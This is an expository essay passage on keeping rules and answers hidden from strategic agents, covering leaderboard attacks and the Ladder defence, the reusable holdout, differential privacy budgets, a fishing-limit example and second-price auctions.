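A designer who can't change a secret can try to restrict the evidence that would reveal it. In 1917, British intelligence decoded the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Publishing it would help bring the United States into the war, but could also show the Germans that Britain was reading their messages. Swire recounts that the British made the telegram appear to have leaked from the Mexican government, so the Germans saw it published but drew the wrong conclusion about how it got out.

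Machine learning competitions have a harder problem, because they have to give competitors useful feedback. The organizers keep a *test set* of questions with hidden answers, and competitors submit predictions and get a score meant to show how well their model would do on new questions. But a competitor who submits often enough can learn the hidden answers from the scores.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A competitor can submit any set of answers, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 1,001 submissions, they know every answer. They can also get an inflated score much sooner without looking at the questions:

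1. They submit 100 sets of random answers. Most score a little above or below 50%.
2. They reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which brings those sets above 50%.
3. For each question, they take a majority vote among the 100 sets.

The combined answers will get about 60% of the test set right, but still only 50% of new questions. With 1,000 random submissions, the test set score rises to about 79%.

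Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a defence in *The Ladder*. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 5 percentage points, a set of random answers has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating 50% by enough to register. The competitor therefore can't tell which sets to reverse, and the vote doesn't improve the score.

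The defence works because the displayed score can improve only a few times. With a step of 5 points, it can rise at most 20 times between 0 and 100%, however often the competitor submits. Every other submission gets the same reply as the one before it. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the displayed best score grows only very slowly with the number of submissions. The drawback is that honest competitors get no credit for a real improvement of 4 points.

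Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, address a similar problem in data analysis. A researcher explores one set of data and checks the findings on a second, hidden set, the *holdout*. For each finding, their method compares the results from the two sets. If the results roughly agree, it returns the one from the first set, which the researcher already knew. If they don't, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and subtracts from a limited budget. In a simulation where the data contained no real patterns, repeated use of an ordinary holdout made a useless model seem more than 60% accurate, while the new method kept the estimate close to the true 50%.

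These precautions may matter less for honest competitors than the theory suggests. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, which bases its final rankings on data that entrants have had no feedback about. They found little evidence of serious overfitting to the earlier scores. But those competitors were mostly trying to build good models rather than extract the answers.

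Choosing what to publish can inflate scores even without an attack. Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular chatbot ranking before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score will be about two standard errors above their true level by chance alone.

### Differential privacy and its budget

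The noise in the reusable holdout comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing facts about a group while hiding each member's data. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The *privacy loss*, ε, limits how much one record can affect the answer. If ε is 0.1, the factor e^ε is 1.105, so an answer can raise the odds that the data include a particular record by at most 10.5%. Differential privacy also protects a holdout, because a researcher can't tailor a model to the records one by one if no single record has much effect on the answers.

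The authority can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε to any count it publishes, such as the number of boats that paid a fine. When ε is 0.1, the published count is typically off by about 10. An error of that size hardly matters in a fleet of 10,000 boats, but it makes the count useless in a fleet of five.

Privacy losses add up over repeated answers, just as evidence about a catch limit does. Two answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined loss of up to 0.2, and 47 such answers can, in the worst case, shift the odds a hundredfold. Someone who asks the same question 100 times and averages the replies cuts the noise to about a tenth. More careful calculations give a smaller total when there are many tiny losses. For 10,000 answers with an ε of 0.01 each, the simple sum is 100, but the total is about 6.3 if we accept a failure probability of one in a million. The total still grows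 with each answer, so the designer has to set a limit on it and stop answering when it is reached.

Differential privacy protects individual records, so it can't hide a rule that applies to everyone. The authority could conceal whether a particular boat paid a fine, but the statistics would still show that fines begin above 12 tons. To hide the limit in the same way, it would have to randomize the fines themselves. With ε at 0.1, it could fine 5.5% of excess catches and 5% of legal ones. Owners would learn very little from each outcome, but the fines would no longer deter them. Exceeding the limit would cost them only an extra $20 a month on average, while two more tons bring in $1,000.

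### Rules that agents may know

The authority could avoid all this by choosing a rule that works when everyone knows it. The simplest is a published limit of 10 tons, but the scales are imprecise. If they can be wrong by two tons, an owner who wants to be sure of avoiding a fine will land only 8. A small-boat owner then loses $1,000 a month, and the fleet leaves 10 tons of fish in the lake that it could have safely caught. More accurate scales would reduce the loss, so the authority can compare their price with the value of the extra fish.

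Suppose the lake has a good year and the authority can sell one permit to land five extra tons. The permit is worth $5,000 to the owner of the big boat and $2,500 to each small-boat owner. In a *second-price auction*, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all the owners bid what the permit is worth to them, the big boat's owner gets it for $2,500.

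No owner can gain by bidding more or less than the permit is worth to them. A lower bid doesn't change what they pay if they win, but it could lose them a permit they would have been glad to buy. A higher bid changes whether they win only if someone else has bid more than the permit is worth to them, and then they would pay too much. Knowing the rule therefore helps owners bid honestly, and playing the auction a hundred times doesn't reveal a better strategy for an owner acting alone.

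The authority gives up some money for this, since the winner would have paid up to $5,000. Owners can also collude. If the big boat's owner pays the other four to bid nothing, the permit costs nothing, and owners who meet at every auction have time to arrange this. The authority can limit its loss by publishing a minimum price.
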